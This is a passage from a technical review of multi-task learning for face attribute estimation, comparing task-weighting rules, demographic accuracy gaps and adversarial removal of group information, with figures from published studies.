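The 2018 proposal also adjusted the task weights during training. The alternative is to fix them, either at equal values or at values found by trial and error. In *Dynamic Multi-Task Learning for Face Recognition with Facial Expression*, Ming, Xia and colleagues (2019) tested fixed weights on a network with two tasks, verifying a person's identity despite their facial expression and recognising the expression. They varied the weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and equal weights gave neither task its best result.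 Such a search needs 11 training runs for two tasks and 66 for three. Fixed weights also can't adjust when one task becomes easy halfway through training while another is still hard.

Ming and colleagues wanted the harder task to get more weight. They attached a small extra layer to the end of the shared layers, whose outputs are the task weights and always add up to 1. This layer has a loss of its own:

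$$L_w=\sum_t \frac{w_t}{L_t},\qquad \sum_t w_t=1$$

If the age task has a loss of 2.0 and the gender task a loss of 0.5, equal weights give an $L_w$ of 0.5/2.0 + 0.5/0.5 = 1.25. Weights of 0.8 for age and 0.2 for gender lower it to 0.8/2.0 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.8, so training moves weight towards age. If the losses never changed, this would continue until age had all the weight. In practice the age loss should fall as its weight grows, and weight can then shift back to gender.

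The separate loss is meant to keep the weights from shifting toward the easy task. An earlier face recognition network by Yin and Liu, which Das and colleagues cite, learned its task weights from the total loss, along with its other parameters. In the example, equal weights give a total of 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. The quickest way to reduce this total is to move weight to the easy task. Weights of 0.2 for age and 0.8 for gender bring it down to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 without improving either prediction. Ming and colleagues argue that such a network keeps training the task it has already learned and neglects the one it has not. Both designs can be called "dynamic loss weight adjustment", but they move the weights in opposite directions.

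### Setting them by gradient size

Training updates the network using the gradient of the loss rather than its value, so a large loss does not always have a large effect on the network. GradNorm, which Zhao Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore compares the tasks' gradients, usually those for the last shared layer. It works in four steps.

1. For each task, compute the length of the weighted gradient, $G_t=\lVert w_t\nabla L_t\rVert$, and take the average over tasks, $\bar G$.
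2. Divide each task's current loss by its loss at the start of training. Divide the result by the average of this fraction over all tasks. The outcome, $r_t$, is above 1 for a task that has learned more slowly than the others.
3. Set a target length for each task's gradient, $\bar G\,r_t^{\alpha}$. The developer chooses $\alpha$, and a higher value favours slow tasks more strongly.
4. Move the task weights a little to reduce $\sum_t|G_t-\bar G\,r_t^{\alpha}|$, and rescale them so that their sum stays the same.

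Suppose both weights are 1 and the gradients have lengths of 4 for age and 1 for gender, an average of 2.5. The age loss has fallen to 60 per cent of its starting value and the gender loss to 40 per cent, so $r$ is 1.2 for age and 0.8 for gender. With $\alpha=1$, the target lengths are 3 and 2. Weights of 0.75 for age and 2 for gender would meet these targets, and rescaling them to sum to 2 gives about 0.55 and 1.45. Age, the slower task, has the smaller weight, but its weighted gradient at the shared layer is still 1.5 times as long as gender's.

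### Setting them by uncertainty

A third approach treats a persistently high loss as a sign that the labels are noisy. Two annotators will usually agree about whether somebody is smiling but may differ by years about the person's age, and no amount of training can remove that disagreement. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation*, applied this idea to gender, age and ethnicity. Their network learns a number $\sigma_t$ for each task, which stands for its noise, and minimises

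$$L=\sum_t\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2}L_t+\log\sigma_t\right)$$

The task weight is $1/\sigma_t^2$. Without the second term, the network could bring the loss close to zero by making every $\sigma_t$ enormous. The second term, a logarithm, prevents this because it grows with $\sigma_t$. For a given task loss $L_t$, the minimum is at $\sigma_t^2=2L_t$, which gives a weight of $1/(2L_t)$. In the example above, age has a loss of 2.0 and gets a weight of 0.25, while gender has a loss of 0.5 and gets a weight of 1. Each then contributes 0.5 to the weighted sum. With these weights, a 10 per cent cut in the age loss reduces the sum by as much as a 10 per cent cut in the gender loss, however large the two losses are.

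The formula is a simplification that holds when $\sigma_t$ is close to 1. This condition may not be met on UTKFace, where the age task's share of the total weight became very low.

### Should hard tasks get more weight or less?

The first and third rules weight the same pair of losses in opposite ways, and which rule is right depends on why a loss is high. Extra weight helps if the network has not yet learned a task that it could learn, but if the labels are noisy, it makes the shared layers fit the labelling errors.

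The scale of the loss can matter more than either. Yu, He and colleagues turn age into a series of yes-or-no questions (is this person older than 1, older than 2, and so on) and add up the losses. For the ages in UTKFace, this can produce more than a hundred terms, compared with one for gender. A low weight for age may only offset the number of terms. The difficulty rule, applied to the same network, would increase the weight for age because the summed loss is large. GradNorm is less affected because it divides each loss by its own starting value.

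Published results do not settle the matter, because each paper tested its own rule on its own tasks. Yu, He and colleagues did compare learned weights with weights they had tuned by hand on UTKFace and on Adience, a set of photographs labelled by age group and gender. The table gives the accuracy on each task for all faces combined.

| Task accuracy (%) | Weights set by hand | Weights from uncertainty |
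|---|---|---|
| Age group, Adience | 83.70 | 86.59 |
| Gender, Adience | 94.13 | 95.75 |
| Age group, UTKFace | 62.48 | 64.74 |
| Gender, UTKFace | 90.70 | 90.91 |
| Ethnicity, UTKFace | 78.80 | 78.98 |

The average age error on UTKFace also fell, from 5.96 years to 5.32. The gain for gender on UTKFace is too small to mean much, because an accuracy of 91 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points even if all 23,708 photographs had been in the test set. The ethnicity result is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 78.98 per cent in one table and 79.98 in another.

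The underlying network may matter more than the weighting rule. Sundriyal (2020), in the master's thesis *Simultaneous Detection of Face Attributes via Multi-Task Learning*, also trained networks for the same three tasks on UTKFace with learned weights. The best version, which started from a network already trained on faces, reached 98.47 per cent for gender and 87.56 per cent for ethnicity. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have split the photographs differently, but the difference in gender accuracy is more than thirty times the gain from better weights in the table.

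Sundriyal also notes that weights alone may not balance the tasks. Some tasks finish learning before others, and the slower ones then keep changing the shared layers, which can damage performance on the finished tasks. The thesis proposes to stop training the shared layers as soon as the first task has converged. This protects the fast task, but the slower ones must rely on shared features that stopped improving early.

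### Balanced tasks and unbalanced groups

None of these rules refers to demographic groups. Yu, He and colleagues also examined their network's errors on UTKFace by combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Age estimation was less accurate for teenagers than for other age groups, gender classification was less accurate for women than for men, and ethnicity classification was less accurate for Asian children. They attribute these errors to the uneven dataset and the limits of their method. They also suggest more specific causes, which they did not test, such as makeup for women and less distinct skin colour for Asian children.

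The loss formula explains why better task weights need not remove such gaps. Each group counts in a task's average loss in proportion to its size. With $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of the photographs and $L_{t,g}$ for the average loss on task $t$ in that group,

$$L=\sum_t w_t\,L_t=\sum_t w_t\sum_g p_g\,L_{t,g}$$

Suppose the task is gender classification, the protected attribute is ethnicity, and 90 per cent of the training photographs come from group A and 10 per cent from group B. The task's loss is then 0.9 times group A's loss plus 0.1 times group B's. Doubling the task weight changes these factors to 1.8 and 0.2, and cutting it to a tenth changes them to 0.09 and 0.01, but the ratio stays at 9 to 1. The ratio also stays the same if the weight changes during training, because at each step the weight multiplies both groups' losses by the same number.

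A task's average loss can also hide the group with the worst results. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the faces and group B 10%, the gender loss is 0.1 for group A and 1.2 for group B, and the age loss is 0.4 for both. The average gender loss is 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21, so the difficulty rule would treat gender as the easier task and move weight to age, even though the network does worst on gender for group B. The uncertainty rule would favour gender here, but group A would still count nine times as much as group B. That rule also assumes that a task's labels are equally noisy for every face. If annotators guess ages less reliably for one ethnicity than for another, a single $\sigma$ for the age task cannot capture the difference.

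Changing the ratio takes weights on photographs instead of tasks. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), a study of age bias in recognising facial expressions, gives each training photograph the weight

$$w_{s,a}=\frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of photographs with expression $s$ from age group $a$, and $N_{\min}$ is the smallest such number in the dataset. Expression is the task here, and age defines the groups. If there are 900 photographs of smiling young adults and 100 of smiling old people, and 100 is the smallest count, each young face gets a weight of 1/9 and each old face a weight of 1. Both groups then contribute equally to the loss. The same weights would turn the 9 to 1 ratio above into 1 to 1. The study applied them inside its multi-task network as well, so it combined the two methods and did not rely on task learning to correct the imbalance. Weighting has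 a cost of its own, because a mislabelled photograph from the small group now does nine times as much damage as one from the large group. (Other methods add a fairness penalty to the loss, which acts on the gap directly.)

### How task weights can still move a gap

The gap in results between groups can change even when the ratio in the loss stays the same. The task weight changes only the size of each training step for the gender head, but the other tasks also train the shared layers, and their gradients can happen to help one group more than another.

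Suppose there are again nine photographs from group A for each one from group B. For one parameter in the shared layers, the gradient of the gender loss is −0.1 in group A and 0.7 in group B, so group A would benefit from a slightly higher value and group B from a much lower one. The average over photographs is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.02, so training on gender alone raises the parameter and makes group B's gender loss worse. If an age task with a gradient of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1 is added, the sum becomes −0.02 + 0.03 = 0.01, which lowers the parameter and improves group B's gender loss. With an age gradient of −0.3, the added task would instead make group B's gender loss even worse than training on gender alone. The outcome depends on whether the features useful for age are also the ones the network lacks for classifying gender in group B, which no weighting rule measures.

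Task weights can also affect how accurately the network classifies new photographs, where most of the gap between groups arises. The network has fewer examples of a small group to generalise from, so that group may gain more than a large one when training on another task discourages memorising. It may also lose more if the weights shift away from a task before the network has learned to classify rarer faces.

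In some networks, the tasks are trained on different photographs. If the age labels come from a balanced collection and the gender labels from one with few faces from group B, putting more weight on age gives group B more influence over the shared layers. This cannot happen with UTKFace, which has all three labels for each face. But under Ming and colleagues' rule, the weights come from a layer that receives the photograph's features, so they can differ from face to face. If the training program also computes the losses separately for each photograph, this layer could learn to put more weight on gender for faces that resemble group B's, and the 9 to 1 ratio would no longer hold.

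Measuring any of these effects requires two versions of one network that differ only in their task weights, and a comparison of their error rates for every group. Yu, He and colleagues trained such a pair, one with weights set by hand and one with learned weights, but compared only their average results over all faces.

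## Whether sharing a network narrows the gaps by itself

To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers have to train single-task and multi-task networks that are otherwise identical, without a fairness penalty, and compare the gaps between demographic groups. Few have done this for faces. In the most careful comparison, sharing slightly widened the gender gap on one task and hardly changed it on another. A master's thesis reports that sharing greatly narrowed the gap between young and old faces, but a shift in the decision threshold could explain most of that change.

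### The same network with one task or two

Wang and colleagues trained networks on CelebA to predict "Attractive" and "Smiling", with gender as the protected attribute. The shared layers came from ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and each task had its own two-layer head. The single-task networks had the same design without the other task's head. In the multi-task network, they gave each task a weight of 0.5.

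They repeated the comparison on UCI-Adult, a dataset of 1994 US census records. A much smaller network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had any capital gains. The table gives averages over 100 runs. The gap is the difference in false positive rate between women and men.

| Task | Error, single-task | Error, multi-task | Gap, single-task | Gap, multi-task | Relative change in gap |
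|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive (CelebA) | 0.2030 | 0.2035 | 0.2716 | 0.2846 | +4.8% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 0.0784 | 0.0783 | 0.0145 | 0.0137 | −5.4% |
| High income (UCI-Adult) | 0.1659 | 0.1656 | 0.1200 | 0.1205 | +0.3% |
| Capital gains (UCI-Adult) | 0.1313 | 0.1299 | 0.0661 | 0.0738 | +11.6% |

On CelebA, sharing a network barely changed the error rates, but one gap widened by about 5 per cent and the other narrowed by about as much. The average relative gap would not show this, because the two changes almost cancel out. On the capital gains task, sharing reduced errors by about 1 per cent but increased the gap by 11.6 per cent, so sharing can make predictions both more accurate and less fair.

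These percentage changes are small in absolute terms. The gap grew by 1.3 percentage points on "Attractive" and 0.8 on capital gains. On "Smiling" it shrank by less than 0.1 points, or less than one mistake per 1,000 unsmiling faces. Wang and colleagues tested the differences at the 95 per cent confidence level, and their discussion calls only the increase on capital gains significant. Averaging over 100 runs removes most of the randomness of training, but a small difference could still be specific to the test photographs. The clearest result for faces is that sharing changed the gaps very little. The gap on "Attractive" was about 27 points without sharing and 28 with it.

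It is also unclear which group's results changed, because Wang and colleagues report the size of each gap but not the separate rates for women and men. They don't give true positive rates for this comparison either, and the gap in those rates could have moved in the opposite direction.

### Accurate runs and fair runs

The result for equal task weights might not hold for other weights, so Wang and colleagues trained the multi-task network another 10,000 times on the census data, varying the weight for income between 0 and 1 and giving the remainder to capital gains. They then selected the runs on the Pareto frontier for accuracy, where no other run had a lower error on one task without a higher error on the other. These runs were far from the Pareto frontier for fairness, which is defined in the same way using the two gaps. A developer who chose the weights for accuracy alone would therefore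 miss networks with much smaller gaps.

Those networks may not be worth using, though, because the fairness frontier does not account for errors. Comparing runs with similar error rates is more useful.

In a later experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues looked at gaps and errors together, and the results seem at first to contradict the 100-run averages. They trained each of their methods 20,000 times on the census data and on two other datasets without faces. For each method, they reported one run from the frontier between average gap and average error, both measured relative to single-task networks. The table shows the results for multi-task training without a fairness penalty.

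| Dataset | Gap relative to single-task | Error relative to single-task |
|---|---|---|
| UCI-Adult | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| German credit records | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| US law students | 0.35 | 0.98 |

These results may overstate the benefit of sharing, which appears to cut the gaps by two thirds or more and, on two datasets, to reduce errors as well. The shared-network runs come from a frontier that Wang and colleagues drew using test results, and they describe no such selection for the single-task networks. Among 20,000 runs, some will have small gaps by luck, especially on the German records, where the test set had only 200 people. The best of 20,000 single-task runs might look just as good. The 100-run averages are better evidence about sharing because they don't depend on selecting particular runs.

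### A thesis that found a much smaller age gap

Sundriyal also compared single-task and multi-task networks on CelebA, but with gender and age as the tasks. CelebA labels age only as young or old, and the training set had 126,788 young faces and 35,982 old ones. The bias comparison used age as both the task and the protected attribute.

| Accuracy on the age task (%) | Single-task | Multi-task |
|---|---|---|
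| Young faces | 96.10 | 87.59 |
| Old faces | 55.73 | 84.46 |
| All faces | 86.30 | 86.83 |

The accuracy gap between young and old faces fell from 40 percentage points to 3. The overall accuracy figures imply that about 76 per cent of the 19,963 test faces were young. By that estimate, the multi-task network made about 1,400 fewer mistakes on old faces and 1,300 more on young ones. The error rate for young faces tripled, and total mistakes fell by only about 100.

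A single-task network could make much of the same trade between accuracy on young and old faces if the developer lowered the probability threshold for labelling a face as old. Suppose the network's scores for young and old faces follow two bell curves of the same width. If the developer moved the threshold until accuracy on young faces fell to 87.6 per cent, accuracy on old faces would rise from 56 to about 77 per cent. The multi-task network reached 84 per cent, so it may also have been better at telling young faces from old ones, but by this rough calculation most of the narrowing would need only a new threshold. Sundriyal did not compare the networks at several thresholds, which would have shown whether the multi-task network was better at telling them apart.

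Even the remaining improvement may not come from sharing, because Sundriyal also gave the multi-task network learned task weights and stopped training its shared layers early. The thesis reports no repeated runs, so the role of chance is unknown. It also claims a reduction in gender bias, but its discussion gives figures only for age.

These results do not contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because Sundriyal compared results for the two possible answers to one question, while Wang and colleagues compared results for women and men on tasks other than gender. A network can become better balanced between "young" and "old" while its age errors become less equal between women and men.

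### Accuracy without group results

Improving accuracy for everyone would be a reason to share a network even if the gaps stayed the same. Antipov, Baccouche and colleagues (2017) tested whether sharing improves accuracy in *Effective Training of Convolutional Neural Networks for Face-Based Gender and Age Prediction*, using a small network trained on about 250,000 photographs of celebrities. Some versions started from scratch, and others had first learned to recognise individual people, a step called pretraining.

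| Training | Gender accuracy (%) | Average age error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, single-task | 92.8 | 6.05 |
| From scratch, multi-task | 93.9 | 5.96 |
| Pretrained, single-task | 95.0 | 5.96 |
| Pretrained, multi-task | 94.5 | 5.96 |

Sharing a network helped with both age and gender when the network was trained from scratch. After pretraining, sharing made no difference to age and lowered gender accuracy by half a percentage point, which is close to the sampling error on a test set of 3,540 photographs. Antipov and colleagues conclude that pretraining on face recognition already teaches a network the general facial features it would otherwise learn from a second task. Developers often start from pretrained networks, so they may gain little from sharing except reduced computation.

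Sundriyal found larger benefits, even though the networks in that study were also pretrained on faces. With ResNet-50, which is deeper than ResNet-18, gender accuracy on UTKFace rose from 94.82 per cent with a single-task network to 98.41 with a multi-task one. The smaller training set of 10,517 photographs may partly explain this, since a second task helps most when examples are scarce. But gender accuracy also rose on the much larger CelebA, from 96.85 to 98.79 per cent. The single-task networks may also have been weak, since Antipov and colleagues reached 98.7 per cent on their own test set with a pretrained ResNet-50 that predicted only gender.

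Antipov and colleagues had an unusually good test set for measuring gaps between groups, with 30 men and 30 women of every age from 12 to 70. They published only the overall results for this comparison, so it is unknown whether sharing a network helped women as much as men, or young people as much as old people.

### Why sharing can help one task and harm another

A second task can add features to the shared layers that contain information about a person's demographic group, and that information can either correct a bias or create one.

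Training a network to detect a second attribute can reduce or increase its errors on the first, depending on the correlations in the training data. For example, lipstick might make mouths look more smiling to a network that detects smiles from mouth shape. A woman with a neutral expression who should score 0.4 would then score 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. If the network also learns to detect lipstick, the head that predicts smiling can correct this error by subtracting 0.2 from the score of anyone who wears it. But if most women with lipstick in the training photographs are smiling, the head may reduce its average loss by adding 0.2 instead. This would raise the woman's score to 0.8 and put more women with neutral expressions above the threshold.

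Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, used artificial data to show that the size of the shared layers also matters. They generated 1,000 points with two features each. One feature was truly related to the label, as mouth shape is to smiling. The other was a misleading shortcut, like makeup, that matched the label for 900 points and contradicted it for the other 100. The shortcut was also less noisy, so a network trained only to predict the label relied on it and did badly on the 100 exceptions.

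Kulkarni and colleagues then added a task that favours the true feature: recovering the original features after they had mixed in random noise. In their set-up, the best weight for recovering a feature with variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$w=\frac{\sigma^2+1}{\sigma^2+1+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}$$

With a noise variance of 1, this gives 0.62 for the true feature (variance 0.6) and 0.52 for the shortcut (variance 0.1). The second task therefore pulls the shared layer towards the true feature. Whether this helped the minority depended on the limit the researchers set on the total size of the shared layer's weights.

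| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label task only | 64.15 | 48.30 |
| Label task and recovery task | 94.02 | 0.0 |

Adding the task helped under the tight limit because the two features had to compete for weight, and the network relied on the true one. Under the loose limit, the shared layer had room for both features, so the label head could keep using the shortcut, and the network misclassified every point in the worst-served group.

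The effects on real data were much smaller. Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network to tell land birds from water birds, where the background was the shortcut, and added the task of filling in hidden parts of the image. Worst-group accuracy stayed at 80.1 per cent. In a similar test on toxic online comments, it rose from 51.6 to 58.3 per cent, but the results varied so much between runs that the gain is uncertain. Limiting the shared features as well brought gains of about 2 percentage points on both datasets. Without pretraining, the combined method reduced worst-group accuracy on the birds from 4.5 to 1.7 per cent. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that the network could not learn the second task well enough from so few images.

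Pretraining had opposite effects in the two studies. In Antipov and colleagues' study, sharing a network no longer improved average accuracy once the network was pretrained, while in Kulkarni and colleagues' study, sharing helped the worst-served group only with pretraining. The second tasks were very different, so these results don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to infer a group's results from the average. Wang and colleagues did not examine which features their shared layers had learned, so the cause of the opposite changes on "Attractive" and "Smiling" is unknown.

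### More recent comparisons

Newer work on faces rarely tests sharing alone, so it has done little to settle the question. Hu and colleagues compared their method with other multi-task and fairness methods rather than with single-task networks, and Roy and Ntoutsi had no single-task networks trained for accuracy alone. *Bridging the gap in FER* tested multi-task learning among several remedies for age bias in recognising facial expressions. Together, the remedies greatly reduced the bias against old people, sometimes at the expense of children and younger adults. Only one of the study's datasets included old people.

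Studies of other kinds of data have found mixed results too. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2023), which covered text and clinical records, found that multi-task training could do worse on accuracy, fairness or both without a fairness penalty than with one. *U-Fair* (2025), a study of depression detection, compared single-task and multi-task networks on two datasets. The multi-task networks generally did better on one dataset and worse on the other, possibly because they came to rely on their easier tasks. On the dataset where sharing helped, weighting the tasks by their uncertainty raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82 but worsened all four fairness scores.

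## Predicting demographic groups as an extra task, to use the information or to remove it

A network's second task can also be to predict the protected attribute itself. For example, a smile classifier can have an extra head that predicts gender, which also defines the groups whose smiling errors a tester compares. Some researchers add such a head so that the shared layers learn how the groups differ and the smile head can account for those differences. Others use it to remove gender information from the shared layers, so that the smile head cannot use gender as a shortcut.

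The network can have the same design in both cases, but the gender loss affects the shared layers differently. With a positive weight on that loss in the shared layers, as in any multi-task network, training moves them towards features that reveal a person's gender, while a negative weight moves them away from such features.

### Giving the network group information

In *InclusiveFaceNet*, Ryu, Adam and Mitchell (2018) at Google gave attribute detectors information about ethnicity and gender. They trained the tasks in stages instead of all at once.

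1. They took a network that already recognised individual people.
2. They added layers that learned to classify ethnicity and gender from a separate set of photographs of famous people, with equal numbers for every combination of the two.
3. They froze these layers, so that later training could not change them.
4. They fed the resulting features into new layers, which learned to detect smiles and other attributes.

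The finished detector never outputs a person's ethnicity or gender. Ryu and colleagues say this protects privacy, although the detector still computes features that reveal both.

Ryu and colleagues tested their method on Faces of the World, which has 6,171 training photographs and 3,086 for evaluation. The task was to classify smiling, and the protected attributes were ethnicity and gender. They withheld the names of the groups to avoid introducing biases attached to the labels. The last column of the table is a control, a network with an added layer of the same size but no group features.

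| Smiling accuracy (%) | Nothing added | Gender features | Ethnicity features | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity subgroup 1 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Ethnicity subgroup 2 | 90.9 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| Ethnicity subgroup 3 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.3 |
| Ethnicity subgroup 4 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Gender 1 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 90.6 |
| Gender 2 | 91.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
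| All faces | 90.57 | 90.76 | 90.96 | 90.80 |

Ethnicity features raised overall accuracy by 0.39 percentage points, or about 12 photographs. The control gained 0.23 points without any group information, so the ethnicity features account for perhaps five of the 12. Ryu and colleagues report that the improvements from gender and ethnicity features are highly significant, with McNemar test statistics of 25.0 and 15.1. But McNemar's statistic cannot exceed the net number of photographs gained, which was about six for gender and 12 for ethnicity, based on the accuracies.

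Adding ethnicity features did not improve accuracy for subgroup 1, the smallest in the training data, and helped subgroup 2, the largest, the most. The gap between the best and worst of the four subgroups grew slightly, from 5.8 to 6.0 points. Ryu and colleagues were aiming for what they call inclusion, meaning better accuracy for minority groups, rather than equal accuracy, and subgroups 3 and 4 did improve a little.

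Gender features widened the gender gap in accuracy from 0.8 to 1.0 points, but narrowed the gap in the average of the false positive and false negative rates from 1.9 to 1.2 points.

On CelebA, ethnicity features slightly improved accuracy on 13 of the 40 attributes and reduced it on five. One of the largest gains was on "Big Lips", where accuracy for one gender rose from 63.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the largest loss was 0.4 points on "Oval Face". Ryu and colleagues think that ethnicity features help most with parts of the face that differ visibly between ethnicities, such as the lips and nose.

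A more direct test is to train the demographic head together with the main task. Majumdar, Singh and Vatsa did this for gender classification in *Attention Aware Debiasing for Unbiased Model Prediction*, following the 2018 network by Das and colleagues. They compared single-task networks with multi-task networks that also predicted the protected attribute, ethnicity or age. The test sets came from MORPH and UTKFace and had balanced groups.

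| Gender accuracy (%) | Single-task | With demographic head | Gap, single-task | Gap, with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black, MORPH | 92.51 / 94.20 | 92.37 / 94.63 | 1.69 | 2.26 |
| Young / old, MORPH | 91.66 / 95.05 | 91.38 / 95.62 | 3.39 | 4.24 |
| White / Asian, UTKFace | 81.50 / 87.00 | 81.37 / 87.50 | 5.50 | 6.13 |
| Young / old, UTKFace | 82.37 / 86.12 | 82.25 / 86.62 | 3.75 | 4.37 |

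In all four comparisons, the group that already had the better results gained and the other lost slightly, so the gap widened while average accuracy rose. But the changes are tiny. The percentages are consistent with test groups of 708 photographs for MORPH and 800 for UTKFace, and if those are the true sizes, no group's result changed by more than four photographs. The comparisons may also not be independent. For each dataset, overall accuracy is identical in the ethnicity and age tests, so both may describe the same networks' answers. The fairest conclusion is that adding a plain demographic head did not narrow the gaps.

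### Treating each group as a task

Oneto, Donini and colleagues (2018), in *Taking Advantage of Multitask Learning for Fair Classification*, used group information in another way. They made each group a task, so that predicting income for women is one task and predicting it for men is another. Their data were census and criminal justice records, not faces, and their models were simpler than neural networks. With $x$ for a person's data and $g$ for the group, the model's score is

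$$f_g(x)=(w_0+v_g)\cdot x$$

The weights $w_0$ are common to everyone, and $v_g$ is an adjustment for the group. Training penalises large adjustments, so the model for a group with few examples stays close to the common model, while the model for a group with many can differ more if the data support it. This design is meant to avoid mostly fitting the largest group, as a single model does, and memorising a small group's few examples, as a separate model for that group tends to do.

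The formula requires the person's group, which some laws do not allow a classifier to use. Oneto and colleagues therefore trained another program to predict the group from the rest of the data, and used its prediction to choose the adjustment. Two people with otherwise identical data then get the same result whatever their actual gender. On the census data, the predicted gender was correct for about 88 per cent of people.

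On the census data, a single model predicting income, with gender as the protected attribute, had an average accuracy of 80.2 per cent. Separate models for women and men averaged 74.5 per cent, and jointly trained group models averaged 90.0 per cent. Adding a requirement of equal true positive rates produced two sets of results, one using people's true gender and the other using predicted gender. One set had an accuracy of 88.3 per cent and a gap of 0.04, and the other had an accuracy of 87.4 per cent and a gap of 0.01. The paper is inconsistent about which set used predicted gender. In the key to the results, predicted gender has the larger gap, but in the conclusions it has the fairer results.

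A further difficulty is that gender is much easier to predict from a face than from census data, so choosing a model by predicted gender would be almost the same as using the person's gender. People whose gender the program gets wrong would also receive the adjustment meant for the other group.

### Training the shared layers until the head can only guess

The opposite approach is to remove group information because a classifier can use it as a shortcut. If most old people in the training photographs are men, an age classifier can raise its estimate for any face that looks male, and so overestimate the ages of young men. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) developed a way to remove such information in *Turning a Blind Eye*. In one experiment, the task was to predict age, the protected attribute was gender, and training alternated between two steps.

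1. The shared layers stay fixed while the gender head learns to predict gender from their features as well as it can.
2. The gender head stays fixed while the shared layers change, so that the age loss falls and the gender head's answers move towards 50 per cent for each gender.

The gender head then trains again to detect any traces of gender in features it did not use before. By the end, its predictions should be no better than chance. This is called adversarial training because the two steps work against each other.

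The first step uses the ordinary classification loss. The second minimises $L_{\text{age}}+\alpha L_{\text{conf}}$, where the added term is the confusion loss

$$L_{\text{conf}}=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that the gender head gives to category $k$, and $K$ is the number of categories. If the head gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the confusion loss is 1.20, whichever category is correct. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5. The weight $\alpha$, which Alvi and colleagues set to 0.1, determines how much removal counts compared with the age task.

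Giving the gender loss a negative weight would be simpler, but it would train the shared layers to make the gender head's predictions wrong. Predictions that are wrong for every face reveal as much about gender as correct ones, because a developer could reverse them.

Alvi and colleagues also tested the method on heavily skewed training sets, this time with gender as the task and age as the attribute to remove. They used photographs of actors from the film site IMDb. One training set contained only women aged 30 or under and men aged 40 or over, and the other had the ages reversed. The test set had equal numbers of women and men in every age category.

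| Gender accuracy (%) | Without removal | With age removed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on young women and older men | 70 | 86 |
| Trained on older women and young men | 62 | 82 |

After training on young women and older men, the ordinary network often labelled older women as men and young men as women. Removing age information made these errors less common. A gender classifier trained on the usual mix of ages reached 99 per cent accuracy, so removal recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. The method allows the age head to learn from different photographs than the gender head. This matters because every feature that reveals gender in the skewed sets also reveals age, so removing all age information would remove gender information too.

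The photographs were also easier to classify than most. The original labels contained many errors, so Alvi and colleagues discarded every image on which Microsoft's face analysis service disagreed with the gender label or differed from the age label by more than 10 years. This left 60,000 of the 150,000 images. In the *Gender Shades* audit, Microsoft's classifier misclassified about a fifth of darker-skinned women, so the cleaning may have removed many of the faces that gender classifiers are most likely to get wrong.

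The results were less clear on the usual mix of IMDb photographs, in which women tend to be younger than men. When predicting age, the single-task network tended to guess too low for women and too high for men. Removing gender information brought the two distributions of predicted ages closer together, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them from 0.049 to 0.027. But accuracy fell from 78.4 to 77.4 per cent for women and from 79.4 to 78.9 per cent for men. The network became fairer by a measure like demographic parity but less fair by the accuracy gap, which grew from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

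In a final experiment, Alvi and colleagues removed several attributes at once. They trained a separate network for each task and then measured how well a classifier could still predict the other attributes from its features. The table shows the accuracies before and after removal. (For ethnicity, they used 14,000 photographs they had sorted into four regions of ancestral origin.)

| Task of the network | Accuracy on the task (%) | Gender from its features | Ethnicity from its features | Age from its features |
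|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79 → 74 | 99 → 56 | 83 → 25 | – |
| Ethnicity | 94 → 95 | 99 → 51 | – | 58 → 12 |
| Gender | 99 → 99 | – | 85 → 26 | 70 → 12 |
| Random guessing | – | 50 | 25 | 8 |

Removal was nearly complete, and only the age network lost accuracy on its own task. But these figures measure the information left in the features, not how errors are spread across groups. Alvi and colleagues do not give the gender network's error rates by ethnicity, so those rates may not have become more equal. A network can still make more errors on a group with few training photographs, even after information about group membership is removed from the features.

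Before removal, a classifier could identify gender with 99 per cent accuracy from the features of a network trained only to predict age. This may explain why adding gender or ethnicity features changed so little in the experiments by Ryu and by Majumdar, because the networks probably had much of that information already.

A target of equal probabilities suits categories better than ordered quantities such as age in years. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (2019) instead trains the shared layers to remove the correlation between the demographic head's predictions and the true values. In its test on faces, the task was gender classification and the protected attribute was skin shade, on a six-step scale. After training, the features no longer formed visible clusters by shade.

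### Keeping the information for one head and hiding it from another

A network can't accurately predict an attribute from shared layers if information about that attribute has been removed from them. If Das and colleagues had removed ethnicity from the shared layers of their network to make gender classification fairer across ethnicities, its ethnicity predictions would have been no better than guesses. Alvi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate network for each task and removing only the other attributes from it. But this gives up the saving in computation that makes sharing layers attractive.

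*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) describes DebFace, a single network that recognises individual people and also predicts their gender, age and ethnicity. Its shared layers produce four separate lists of 512 features, one for each task, and each task's head learns to make its prediction from its own list.

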